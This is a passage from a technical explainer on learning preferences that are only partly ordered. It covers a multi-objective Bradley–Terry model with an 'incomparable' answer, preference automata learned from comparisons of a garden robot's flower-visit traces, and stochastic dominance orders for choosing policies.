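| The first trajectory is ahead on every objective, by an ever larger amount | First is better |
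| The second is ahead on every objective, by an ever larger amount | Second is better |
| The difference shrinks to zero on every objective | Equally good |
| Each is ahead on some objective, by an ever larger amount | Incomparable |

Their own model, the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that Bradley–Terry uses:

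$$P(\text{label}) = \frac{e^{h_{\text{label}}}}{e^{h_\succ} + e^{h_\prec} + e^{h_\sim} + e^{h_\parallel}},$$

$$h_\succ = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_\prec = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_\sim = \alpha, \qquad h_\parallel = \gamma\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average of the entries of $\delta$. The square root measures how unevenly the advantage is spread over the objectives, and is zero when the first trajectory leads by the same amount on each. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the rater answers "equally good" and "incomparable", and $\gamma$ sets how strongly conflict affects the answers. With one objective and no "incomparable" answers, the formula reduces to Davidson's tie model. If ties are also excluded, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

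Take two objectives with $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. If $\delta = (2, -2)$, the entries sum to 0, so both preference scores are 0, and the square root is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. The exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, so the probability of "incomparable" is $16.92/20.57 \approx 82$ percent. If $\delta = (2, 2)$, the preference scores are 2 and −2, and the square root is 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 0.14, 1.65 and 1, so the probability of "first is better" is $7.39/10.17 \approx 73$ percent.

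When the difference is $(2, 0)$, the first trajectory is better on one objective and equal on the other, so it is better overall under the multi-utility rule. But with $\gamma = 1$, the most likely answer is "incomparable".

| $\delta$ | $\gamma$ | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 1 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
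| (2, 0) | 1 | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 40% | 5% | 24% | 30% |
| (2, −2) | 0.5 | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |

This happens because the square root measures disagreement in size and ignores sign, as Drago and colleagues acknowledge. They propose also requiring that a clear preference be more likely than incomparability whenever one trajectory dominates the other. For two objectives, $\gamma$ must then be below $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, but a lower $\gamma$ also weakens the response to a real conflict, as the last row of the table shows. For three objectives, $\gamma$ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61, and for four or more, no value satisfies all the conditions.

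A low $\gamma$ also lets a large gain outweigh a small loss. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, "first is better" is more likely than "incomparable" when the gain on one objective is more than about 5.8 times the loss on the other. The boundary between the two answers coincides with dominance only when $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{2}$.

### Why training gets harder

Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of $-\log P(\text{label})$, as in ordinary RLHF. For Bradley–Terry, this loss is a convex function of the difference in utility, which means roughly that its graph curves upwards everywhere. If the utility is also linear in its parameters, any local minimum is a global one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets the conditions in the first table has a loss that is convex for all four labels.

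Along the line $\delta = (x, -x)$, "incomparable" should be the most likely label at both ends, where the conflict is extreme, and "equally good" should be the most likely in the middle. If the probability of "incomparable" dips in the middle, its loss has a hump there, so the loss can't be convex.

A model might try to escape by keeping the probability of "incomparable" constant along the line. The rest of the proof rules this out:

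1. The probability of the likeliest of four labels always exceeds 1/4, so at both ends the loss for "incomparable" approaches a finite value. A convex function that levels off at both ends of a line is constant, so the probability of "incomparable" has some fixed value $p$ all along it.
2. In the middle, "equally good" must be more likely than $p$. That makes $p$ less than 1/2. If "equally good" kept a positive probability far out at one end, convexity would force that probability to be at least as high as in the middle, and so above $p$. But "incomparable" has to be likelier there. So the probability of "equally good" falls to zero at both ends.
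3. The two preference labels must then share the remaining $1 - p$ at each end. Each has less than $p$, so each has more than $1 - 2p$, which is above zero. Their losses therefore also level off at both ends, and their probabilities are constant too.
4. With three labels constant, the fourth is constant. So "equally good" has probability zero everywhere, including the middle, where it should be the likeliest label.

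The result depends on the labels themselves, so no cleverer formula with the same four labels can avoid it.

The bounds on estimation error show what it may cost. They assume that utilities are linear in $k$ known features, summed over the steps of a trajectory, and that the rater answers according to the model. If training finds the global minimum from $N$ comparisons, the KL divergence between the true and learned label probabilities is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

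$$R\Lambda\, d^{3/2} k \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta_0)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta_0$. $R$ bounds the size of the parameters and $\Lambda$ the size of the feature differences. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and going from two objectives to three multiplies it by about 1.8. If the rater doesn't follow the model, the bound also includes the distance to the closest model of this kind.

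For a local minimum, Drago and colleagues' upper bound includes an extra term proportional to the overall share of "incomparable" answers, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. The guarantee is therefore weakest when raters answer "incomparable" most often, though the bound doesn't show that training will go wrong in those cases. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the global minimum by solving a finite number of convex problems, but nobody has such a procedure for three.

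### What the labels reveal

Even unlimited labels can't fully determine the utilities. The formula depends on $\delta$ only through the sum of its entries and their spread. Suppose a rater with $\gamma = 0.5$ sees two trajectories with $\delta = (3, -1)$, so the utilities conflict. The sum is 2, and the spread times $\gamma$ is about 1.41. For a second rater with $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = (2, 0)$, the first trajectory dominates. But the sum and the spread times $\gamma$ are the same as for the first rater, so the two raters give each label with the same probability and can't be distinguished by their labels.

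Drago and colleagues therefore fix $\gamma$ before training and work out what remains uncertain. If the comparisons are varied enough, the labels determine the sum of the objectives, however many there are. With two objectives, they also determine each one, up to swapping the two and the unknown strength of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many solutions fit the labels, because rotating the utility vectors around the line where all entries are equal changes neither the sum nor the spread. For instance, a difference of $(2, -1, -1)$ between two trajectories gives the same label probabilities as $(\sqrt{3}, -\sqrt{3}, 0)$, although the first trajectory is worse on two objectives in one case and on only one in the other.

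"Sufficiently varied" is a real demand. With $k$ features it takes at least $k(k+1)/2$ different feature differences, or 325 for 25 features.

If the developer discards the "equally good" and "incomparable" answers, the remaining ones follow an ordinary Bradley–Terry model whose score is the sum of the objectives. So the model still assumes a fixed rate of exchange between the objectives whenever the rater names a winner. A person whose values conflict need not behave that way. For example, if the parcel raters now press "incomparable" instead of the tie button, no set of sums fits both their even splits against $b$ and their clear preference for $a'$ over $a$.

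But the misfit is much smaller than for Davidson's tie model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be as low as needed, the best fit gives the following.

| Comparison | Recorded: first / incomparable / second | Predicted: first / incomparable / second |
|---|---|---|
| $a'$ and $a$ | 90% / 0% / 10% | 86% / 0% / 14% |
| $a'$ and $b$ | 10% / 80% / 10% | 14% / 80% / 6% |
| $b$ and $a$ | 10% / 80% / 10% | 14% / 80% / 6% |

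The incomparable answers come out right, and the error lies only in how the remaining answers divide. (The conditions in the 2026 paper require $\alpha$ to be positive, which would force some ties into the first row.)

### From rewards to policies

With several rewards, usually no single policy is best. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every reward and better on one, and these policies form the *Pareto front*. A common way to find them is to choose a weight for each reward, with the weights adding up to 1, and train on the weighted sum. Different weights lead to different policies on the front.

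Suppose training has matched the rater's label probabilities exactly and the developer has set $\gamma$ at or above its true value. Drago and colleagues prove that the learned and true rewards then have the same optimal policies under equal weights. With two objectives, every policy found with other weights is also optimal for some weighting of the true objectives, but the learned rewards may miss some policies that are optimal for the true ones. If the developer sets $\gamma$ to twice its true value, the learned objectives conflict half as much as the true ones, and weights from 0 to 1 on the first learned objective correspond to true weights from only 0.25 to 0.75. A user who puts 90 percent of the weight on speed might never see the policy that suits them.

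With three objectives, the policy is sure to be Pareto optimal only if the weights are fairly close to equal, such as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but not 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With more unequal weights, another policy may dominate it, but none can beat it on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees for more than three objectives as vacuous.

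The only experiment uses a 5 by 5 grid in which an agent moves for 20 steps. One version has two objectives, to reach a target cell in the bottom right corner and to be near the top row. Another adds a third, to avoid cells next to obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated rater labelled 5,000 pairs of trajectories exactly according to the model, and the learner was given the true $\gamma$. With two objectives, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones, apart from constant shifts. With three, the learned rewards mixed the objectives, as the theory predicts. Part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two rewards, and the "top row" reward became positive at the target. The experiment confirms the mathematics under ideal conditions, but it doesn't test whether people use the fourth label as the model assumes.

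### What the model takes for granted

The developer must know the number of objectives in advance. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an engineer who asks for judgments of speed and safety knows that there are two. When the number is unknown, they suggest comparing how well models with different numbers of objectives predict held-out labels. If the developer wrongly settles on two, the model can't represent the gardener who values three types of flower separately, just as a model with one score can't represent Bob.

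The model also treats every "incomparable" answer as a conflict between objectives, but people hesitate for other reasons too. The parameter $\beta$ can account for a steady rate of "incomparable" answers from tired or confused raters, but not for hesitation that varies from pair to pair. For example, a rater who doesn't know how long the tulips will last might hesitate only when the robot visits them late. The model would learn a conflict of values from those answers, even though a weather forecast could have resolved the rater's uncertainty.

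The utility vector can in principle depend on the whole trajectory, so the four labels don't prevent the method from handling the order of events. But the error bounds and the results on what can be learned from the labels assume features that are summed over steps. If the features record only which flower the robot visits, adding more objectives doesn't help distinguish $td$ from $dt$, and the rewards need a memory, as a single reward does.

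## How can a preorder over temporal goals be represented and learned?

Bob's robot needs memory to distinguish $td$ from $dt$, and representing his preference takes more than one number because $p_2$ and $p_3$ are unranked relative to each other. A preference automaton provides both. It tracks events as a reward machine does, but instead of giving rewards along the way, it assigns each finished trace a rank, and some ranks may be incomparable.

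Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu introduced the automaton for planning in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), assuming that the user would supply it. In 2024 Rahmani and colleagues added a procedure that builds one from goals written in temporal logic. In 2025 Rahmani and Fu presented a method for learning one from comparisons.

### Ranks instead of rewards

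A preference automaton is a tuple

$$\langle Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, O, \succeq, \lambda \rangle.$$

$Q$ is a finite set of states, $\Sigma$ is the set of events and $q_0$ is the starting state. The function $\delta$ gives the next state for each state and event. $O$ is a finite set of ranks, $\succeq$ is a partial order on those ranks, and $\lambda$ assigns a rank to each state. To compare two traces, we run each from $q_0$ and look at the ranks of their final states.

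| Ranks of the final states | Relation between the traces |
|---|---|
| The same rank | Indifferent |
| The first trace's rank is higher | First strictly preferred |
| The second trace's rank is higher | Second strictly preferred |
| Two different ranks, neither higher | Incomparable |

Bob's automaton has six states, which the table below labels A to F. The robot starts in A.

| State: what has happened so far | Next state after $t$ | After $d$ | After $o$ | Rank |
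|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing | B | D | E | $p_4$ |
| B: only tulips | B | C | C | $p_3$ |
| C: tulips, then another type | C | C | C | $p_1$ |
| D: only daisies | F | D | F | $p_4$ |
| E: only orchids | F | F | E | $p_4$ |
| F: daisies or orchids, then another type | F | F | F | $p_2$ |

The trace $t$ ends in B, while $dt$ passes through D and ends in F. B has rank $p_3$ and F has rank $p_2$, so the traces are incomparable. A, D and E have the same rank but can't be a single state, because the same event has different results in each. For example, tulips lead from A to a state with rank $p_3$, but from D to one with rank $p_2$.

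The reward machine for Bob's completed ranking needed only four memory states. By the time the second type of flower came, it had already paid for the first, so it could forget which type that was. A preference automaton takes the rank from the final state alone, so it has to keep C and F apart. (It also allows repeated visits to the same type, which is why it separates D from E.)

Rahmani and Fu call a preference *regular* if some preference automaton represents it, and some simple preferences aren't regular. A gardener's preference for more visits over fewer needs a separate rank for every number of visits, but an automaton has finitely many ranks. A Markov reward of 1 per visit represents this preference without any memory. The preference becomes regular if the number of time steps is limited. The bee robot's battery lasts 12 time steps, for example, so 13 states are enough to count visits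 from 0 to 12. Still, automata are much better suited to preferences about which kinds of things happen, and in what order, than to preferences about amounts.

### Building the automaton from written goals

If Bob can state his goals, nobody has to draw the automaton by hand. The LTLf formulas for the garden combine "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\land$) and "or" ($\lor$) with four temporal operators. $\bigcirc\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, $\Diamond\varphi$ that it holds at some step from now on, and $\Box\varphi$ at every step from now on. $\varphi \mathbin{U} \psi$ means that $\psi$ holds at some step and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it.

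| Goal | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | $(\neg d \land \neg o) \mathbin{U} (t \land \bigcirc\Diamond(d \lor o))$ | No daisies or orchids until the robot pollinates tulips, and daisies or orchids at some later step |
| $p_2$ | $\neg t \mathbin{U} \big((o \land \bigcirc\Diamond(d \lor t)) \lor (d \land \bigcirc\Diamond(o \lor t))\big)$ | No tulips until the robot pollinates orchids or daisies, and another type at some later step |
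| $p_3$ | $(\neg d \land \neg o) \mathbin{U} (t \land \Box(\neg d \land \neg o))$ | Tulips, and never daisies or orchids |
| $p_4$ | $\Box(\neg d \land \neg o \land \neg t) \lor (\Diamond o \land \Box(\neg d \land \neg t)) \lor (\Diamond d \land \Box(\neg o \land \neg t))$ | Nothing, only orchids, or only daisies |

The trace $td$ satisfies the first formula because tulips come at step 1 and daisies at step 2. The trace $dt$ doesn't, because daisies come before any tulips.

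Every LTLf formula has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Rahmani and colleagues run these automata in parallel. Each state of the combined machine, called the product, consists of the current state of every automaton, so it determines which formulas the trace satisfies if it ends there.

When a trace satisfies several goals, only its *most preferred* goals count, meaning those for which the trace satisfies no better goal. One trace is at least as good as another if each of its most preferred goals is at least as good as some most preferred goal of the other. The procedure applies this rule to every pair of product states and draws an arrow from one state to the other if the second is at least as good. States with arrows in both directions between them form a group, and the groups become the ranks.

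Rahmani and colleagues work through an example with two events, $a$ and $b$. Goal $\varphi_1$ is that $a$ eventually happens, $\varphi_2$ that $b$ eventually happens, and $\varphi_3$ that neither does. The user prefers $\varphi_1$ to both others, which are incomparable with each other. Each goal's automaton has two states, so the product could have eight, but the robot can reach only four.

| What has happened | Goals satisfied | Most preferred |
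|---|---|---|
| Neither event | $\varphi_3$ | $\varphi_3$ |
| Only $a$ | $\varphi_1$ | $\varphi_1$ |
| Only $b$ | $\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_2$ |
| Both | $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_1$ |

The second and fourth states form one group, which ranks above the other two. A trace with only $b$ and a trace with neither event are incomparable.

If overlapping goals are incomparable, the rule can rank a trace that satisfies one of them above a trace that satisfies both. Suppose the user can't rank $\varphi_1$ against $\varphi_2$ but prefers each of them to $\varphi_3$. After both events, the most preferred satisfied goals are $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, and after $a$ alone the only one is $\varphi_1$. The trace with only $a$ is at least as good as the trace with both, since $\varphi_1$ is at least as good as itself. The trace with both isn't at least as good as the trace with only $a$, because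 $\varphi_2$ isn't at least as good as $\varphi_1$. The automaton therefore ranks $a$ alone strictly above $a$ and $b$ together, which few users would want. To avoid this, the user can add "both $a$ and $b$" as a separate goal and rank it first. The problem doesn't arise in the garden example because Bob's four goals never overlap.

The product can also become very large. For the garden, the smallest automata for the four goals have 4, 5, 3 and 4 states, which allows 240 combinations, but the robot can reach only six of them because the goals depend on the same few facts. If there are instead ten types of flower and a separate goal of eventually visiting each, the goals are independent and all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations are reachable. With twenty types there are about a million. The procedure then has to compare every pair of these states. The automaton for a single complicated formula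 can also be large, in the worst case doubly exponential in the formula's length.

### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

Bob often can't write down his goals but can compare two runs of the robot. Rahmani and Fu start from a sample of such comparisons, each with two traces and one of three labels: the two are equally good, the first is better, or they are incomparable. Swapping the traces covers the case where the second is better. The learner is given the possible events but has to find both the goals and the order on them.

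Many automata fit any sample, including one that only stores the sample's traces and is useless for any others. A small automaton must encode regularities in the traces, so the natural aim is to find the smallest one that fits. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton with at most $k$ states fits a sample is NP-complete. The difficulty lies in finding such an automaton, since checking a proposed one only requires running the traces through it.

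Computer scientists have known since 1978 that it is hard to decide whether an ordinary automaton with at most $k$ states can accept every trace in one given set and reject every trace in another. The proof turns this problem into a question about preferences by labeling all the "accept" traces as equally good, doing the same for the "reject" traces, and labeling every "accept" trace as better than every "reject" trace. A preference automaton that fits these labels must give one rank to all the "accept" traces and a lower one to all the "reject" traces. Making the higher-ranked states accepting gives an ordinary automaton of the same size, and the conversion also works in reverse.

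These hard samples contain no incomparable pairs, so the difficulty comes from finding the right memory, and a learner that assumed a total preorder would face it too. The hardness result is also worst-case, so it does not rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds when the sample contains the right comparisons.

### Learning by merging states

Rahmani and Fu's four-step algorithm adapts RPNI, a method José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992 for learning ordinary automata.

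1. Link every two traces that the person labelled equally good. All traces connected by a chain of links get the same rank.
2. Place one rank above another if the person preferred some trace of the first to some trace of the second. Transitivity then adds further rankings.
3. Build a *prefix tree*, with one state for every beginning of a trace in the sample, including the empty one. If the beginning is itself a trace in the sample, its state has that trace's rank. Other states have no rank yet.
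4. Go through the states from the shortest beginning to the longest and try to merge each with an earlier one. If two states merge, the states that follow them after the same event must merge too. If this would put two different ranks into one state, undo the merge. Otherwise keep it.

The example has two events, $a$ and $b$, and three ranks named after colours. A trace is blue if it has an even number of each event, green if it has an odd number of each, and orange if its total length is odd. Blue and green both rank above orange but are incomparable with each other. The traces in the sample have 15 distinct prefixes, so the prefix tree has 15 states.

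The algorithm first tries to merge $a$ with the empty trace. Their ranks don't clash yet, because $a$ is orange and the empty trace isn't in the sample, so it has no rank. But the event $a$ leads from the empty trace to $a$ and from $a$ to $aa$, so once the first two states merge, $aa$ has to join them. Since $aa$ is blue, its rank clashes with that of $a$, and the algorithm undoes the merge.

The algorithm later tries to merge $aa$ with the empty trace. The event $b$ leads from these two states to $aab$ and $b$, so those must merge too. Neither has a rank. Another $b$ leads to $aabb$ and $bb$, which are both blue. No ranks conflict, so the algorithm keeps the merge.

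The four states that remain at the end record whether the number of $a$'s and the number of $b$'s so far are each odd or even. The learned automaton can therefore compare traces that nobody labelled. For example, it ranks $babb$ (one $a$ and three $b$'s) and $aaaa$ above any trace of odd length, but the two are incomparable with each other.

### What a sample must contain

The algorithm is certain to find the right automaton if the sample is *characteristic*. Roughly, this requires four things:

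- Every transition of the true automaton occurs in some trace of the sample.
- Where two states differ, the sample shows it. Some continuation leads from them to traces that the labels put in different ranks.
- At least one trace in the sample ends in each state.
- The labels, together with transitivity, yield every tie and every strict preference that the person has among the traces in the sample.

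The algorithm finds the smallest correct automaton in time $O(m^3|\Sigma|^2 + |S|^3)$, where $m$ is the total length of the traces, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of events and $|S|$ is the number of comparisons.

A characteristic sample can be small. For Bob's garden, 21 traces are enough.

| Goal | Traces |
|---|---|
| $p_1$ | $td$, $to$, $tdd$, $tdo$, $tdt$ |
| $p_2$ | $do$, $dt$, $od$, $ot$, $dod$, $doo$, $dot$, $ddo$, $ood$ |
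| $p_3$ | $t$, $tt$ |
| $p_4$ | the empty trace, $d$, $o$, $dd$, $oo$ |

The sample contains 22 answers. Seventeen "equally good" answers link the traces within each goal into a chain. Four strict preferences place $p_1$ above $p_2$ and $p_3$, and both of those above $p_4$. The last answer marks $t$ and $do$ as incomparable. Together, the answers determine how Bob ranks traces of every length, but choosing them requires already knowing the automaton.

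### Unranked by default

An "incomparable" answer can add a trace to the tree but has no other effect, because none of the algorithm's four steps uses the label. In the 22-answer sample, deleting the comparison of $t$ with $do$ would not change the automaton the algorithm returns. The algorithm finds $p_2$ and $p_3$ incomparable because no chain of ties and strict preferences connects them in either direction.

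Rahmani and Fu's algorithm leaves a pair unranked until people's answers imply a ranking, whereas a reward model ranks even the pairs that nobody compared, and answers can only change which way the ranking goes. Leaving pairs unranked is the safer default for someone with a truly incomplete preference, but the algorithm can't distinguish pairs that Bob can't rank from pairs he was never asked about. If a sample contained no comparison of $p_1$ with $p_2$, the algorithm would treat them as incomparable, although Bob clearly prefers $p_1$.

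Missing ties do more damage. If no chain of "equally good" answers links $t$ with $tt$, the two traces get different ranks and their states can't merge. The learned automaton then has an extra state and a false gap in the preference, because it represents one visit to the tulips as incomparable with two.

The unused labels could help a learner distinguish the pairs that Bob found incomparable from those that nobody had asked about, so that it could query the second kind next. The learner could also treat a derived ranking that contradicts an "incomparable" answer as a sign of error.

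### The garden experiment

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on random traces from the garden. Each step had four equally likely outcomes: tulips, daisies, orchids or the end of the trace, so the average trace had three events. They drew 10 samples of each size. In one experiment they compared each trace with a third of the others, and in the other, with half. A program answered the comparisons using Bob's true automaton.

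The number of comparisons in the table follows from the set-up. If one comparison counts for both traces, $n$ traces need about $n^2/6$ comparisons in the first experiment and $n^2/4$ in the second. If the partners of each trace were drawn separately, up to twice as many comparisons could be needed.

| Traces | Comparisons (a third) | Correct automata | Comparisons (half) | Correct automata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
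| 50 | 400 | 1 of 10 | 600 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 1,700 | 3 of 10 | 2,500 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 6,700 | 6 of 10 | 10,000 | 9 of 10 |
| 300 | 15,000 | 3 of 10 | 22,500 | 7 of 10 |
| 400 | 27,000 | 4 of 10 | 40,000 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 | 42,000 | 4 of 10 | 62,500 | 9 of 10 |
| 600 | 60,000 | 8 of 10 | 90,000 | 9 of 10 |
| 700 | 82,000 | 9 of 10 | 122,500 | 10 of 10 |

Every characteristic sample produced the correct automaton, as the theorem requires. None of the 100-trace samples was characteristic, but three in each experiment still produced the correct automaton. Computing time wasn't a problem, at about 29 seconds for 700 traces in the first experiment and 40 seconds in the second.

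It would be hard to get this many answers from a real person. At four seconds each, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 10,000 comparisons take about 11 hours and 122,500 take about 136 hours. Those counts are for a preference with four goals and three kinds of event, which a teacher who knew the automaton could convey with 22 comparisons.

Adding traces helped less than comparing the same traces more thoroughly. With 10,000 comparisons among 200 traces, 9 of 10 automata were correct, but with 42,000 comparisons among 500 traces, only 4 of 10 were. In the first experiment, when a sample of 300 or more traces was not characteristic, the only reason was that the labels did not yield some tie or strict preference. The tulips-only goal is a likely cause. Its traces are $t$, $tt$, $ttt$ and so on, so even a large random sample contains only a few of them. To link four such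 traces, Bob must compare at least three of their six pairs, and a random third of all comparisons will often miss a needed pair. A larger sample can make this worse by adding rare traces such as $tttt$, which must also be linked.

### What the learner takes for granted

The simulated Bob never made a mistake, and the algorithm has no way to handle one. If he mistakenly labels one trace in $p_1$ and one in $p_2$ as equally good, all the traces of both goals end up in one rank because ties are transitive, no matter how often he correctly prefers $p_1$. If he mistakenly prefers a trace in $p_4$ to one in $p_1$ even once, the derived order contains a loop and is no longer a partial order. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 100 of 10,000 answers would be wrong.

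Real answers are less reliable than that. Nearly all of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects reversed at least one strict preference between rounds. A Bradley–Terry model allows for such reversals and averages them out, but the automaton learner would need its own noise model before it could be used on human data. It could accept a tie only when several independent answers support it, but this would multiply the number of questions, which is already too high.

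The learner is also given a fixed set of events, which includes pollinating tulips but not flying past them. If Bob also cares whether the robot damages the stems, and damage isn't among the events, then a careful run and a careless one can produce the same trace $td$. Bob prefers the careful run, but any preference automaton over these events must rank the two equally because their traces are identical. No amount of data would fix this, because the traces don't record damage.

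The algorithm works on a complete batch of answers and must start again if another arrives. Rahmani and Fu propose an incremental version and a learner that chooses its own questions as future work. The gap between 22 well-chosen comparisons and thousands of random ones suggests that choosing the questions would help more.

### Learners that choose their questions

Total preorders can already be learned with REMAP, an algorithm from *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023). REMAP learns an automaton whose states have values from an ordered list, such as "safe", "risky", "dangerous" and "fatal". A teacher compares pairs of traces and says which is better or whether they are tied. These answers don't reveal the traces' values, so REMAP stores a variable for each trace. A tie makes two variables equal, and a strict preference becomes an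 inequality. Once the variables form a consistent pattern of states, a constraint solver picks values that fit, and REMAP proposes a complete automaton. The teacher either confirms it or gives a trace on which it is wrong and that trace's correct value.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct automaton with a number of questions that grows only polynomially. They also study a version that tests the proposed automaton on sampled traces, because a person could hardly confirm that a whole automaton is right. This version yields an approximately correct automaton with high probability.

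REMAP doesn't let Bob answer that he can't rank a pair. If he called $t$ and $dt$ equally good instead, the learner would find a total preorder with $p_2$ and $p_3$ tied, which respects all his strict preferences but loses the incomparability. Adding "can't rank" as a fourth answer would require an output list that is only partly ordered, and the solver would have to find that order as well as the values.

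*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines comparisons with direct questions about whether a trace satisfies a specification. It assumes that people never prefer a trace that violates the specification to one that satisfies it. Comparisons can then replace some of the direct questions, so the learner often needs fewer of them. This learner learns one specification, while Rahmani and Fu's learns several goals and the order on them.

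### Weighted logic and learned reward machines

Another line of research keeps the logical formula and learns how much its parts matter. In weighted signal temporal logic, a formula gives each trajectory a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Weights on the parts change the size of that number but never its sign. This makes the method suitable for safety rules, because learning from preferences can't rank a violation above a success. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) fits the weights to pairwise comparisons, longer rankings and demonstrations.

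The result is still one score per trajectory, and it may not express every total ranking. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, consider a formula that requires two quantities $x$ and $y$ to be non-negative. Its score is $\min(w_1 x, w_2 y)$. For four trajectories with $(x, y)$ equal to $(8, \tfrac18)$, $(2, \tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12, 2)$ and $(\tfrac18, 8)$, no choice of weights puts both the first and the last above the two in the middle. The formula cannot produce most of the 24 possible rankings. Joining two copies of it with "or" doesn't change which trajectories satisfy it, but adds enough separate weights to produce all 24. Joining them with "and" doesn't help. A developer who fits such a model may mistake a limit of the formula for a feature of the person's preferences.

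Recent work on reward machines loosens some of the automaton learner's assumptions. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn a reward machine without seeing rewards, event labels or the machine's states, which addresses the reliance on predefined events. They also extend the method to a learner that can request longer versions of chosen trajectories. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses noise in the environment rather than errors in people's comparisons. In both lines of work, the machine outputs ordinary rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), for instance, defines the output as one real number for each state and event, so summing the rewards again ranks every pair of traces.

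A reward machine can represent incomparable outcomes if it outputs a vector. We can replace the ranks in Bob's automaton with the two-score vectors that represent his preference and compare traces as before. The changes in these vectors from step to step then define a reward machine that outputs two rewards at a time. We could in principle train the rewards on Drago and colleagues' four labels and find the machine's memory with a merging algorithm, but none of the methods above does both.

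## How is a policy chosen when outcomes are only partly ordered?

When each plan has only one possible result, a preorder over traces is enough to compare plans. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* (Son and Pontelli, 2005) covers this case. In its example, a traveller has a three-leg trip with ten ways to travel each leg, which gives 1,000 plans, and each plan is a single trajectory. The traveller states preferences in temporal logic, such as never calling a taxi, and the planner looks for the most preferred trajectories.

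Bob's robot can't plan this way because, with rain and a wandering bird, the same policy may achieve $p_1$ one day and only $p_3$ another. Bob's preference automaton compares single traces, so the planner needs a rule that extends the preorder to probability distributions over traces in order to choose a policy. Bob's preorder allows more than one such rule.

### Three ways to compare distributions

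For a total ranking, the usual rule is stochastic dominance. One distribution over outcomes dominates another if, for every level of the ranking, it is at least as likely to produce an outcome at that level or higher, and for some level it is more likely to. When the ranking is partial, "that level or higher" is ambiguous because some outcomes are neither above nor below the level.

Rahmani and colleagues take three versions of the rule from a 1987 paper by William Massey. Each version specifies a family of sets of outcomes. One distribution dominates another if it assigns at least as much probability to every set in the family and more to at least one.

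- The *strong* order uses every increasing set. A set is increasing if, for each outcome in it, everything at least as good is in it too.
- The *weak* order uses one set for each outcome $x$, containing everything at least as good as $x$.
- The *weak\** order also uses one set for each $x$, containing everything except $x$ and the outcomes that $x$ is at least as good as.

The weak order compares policies by their chance of doing at least as well as $x$, and the weak\* order compares them by their chance of avoiding $x$ and everything below it. Outcomes incomparable with $x$ therefore count as failures in the weak order and as successes in the weak\* order. If the ranking is total, no outcomes are incomparable, and all three orders agree.

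For Bob's goals, all three orders compare the probability of getting $p_1$ or $p_2$ and the probability of getting $p_1$ or $p_3$. The weak order adds the probability of $p_1$ alone, the weak\* order adds the probability of avoiding $p_4$, and the strong order adds both. (Each family also contains the empty set and the set of all outcomes, but these always have probability 0 and 1.)

Rahmani and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example whose four outcomes have the same pattern as Bob's goals, so his labels fit these outcomes too. The example has three distributions, here called F, G and H.

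| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| G | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| H | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |

Adding up the entries gives the probability of each set.

| Set | F | G | H | Orders that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p_1\}$ | 50% | 0% | 30% | weak, strong |
| $\{p_1,p_2\}$ | 80% | 50% | 50% | all three |
| $\{p_1,p_3\}$ | 70% | 30% | 30% | all three |
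| $\{p_1,p_2,p_3\}$ | 100% | 80% | 50% | weak\*, strong |

F dominates G and H under all three orders. But the weak order ranks H above G, the weak\* order ranks G above H, and the strong order leaves them incomparable. (The paper prints 1 instead of 0.8 for G on the last set under the strong order, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusions.)

To get from G to H, move 30 percentage points from $p_2$ up to $p_1$ and another 30 from $p_3$ down to $p_4$. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much better $p_1$ is than $p_2$, compared with how much worse $p_4$ is than $p_3$. Suppose $p_1$ has utility 1 and $p_4$ has utility 0. The average utility then changes by

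$$0.3\,\big(1 - u(p_2)\big) - 0.3\,u(p_3) = 0.3\,\big(1 - u(p_2) - u(p_3)\big),$$

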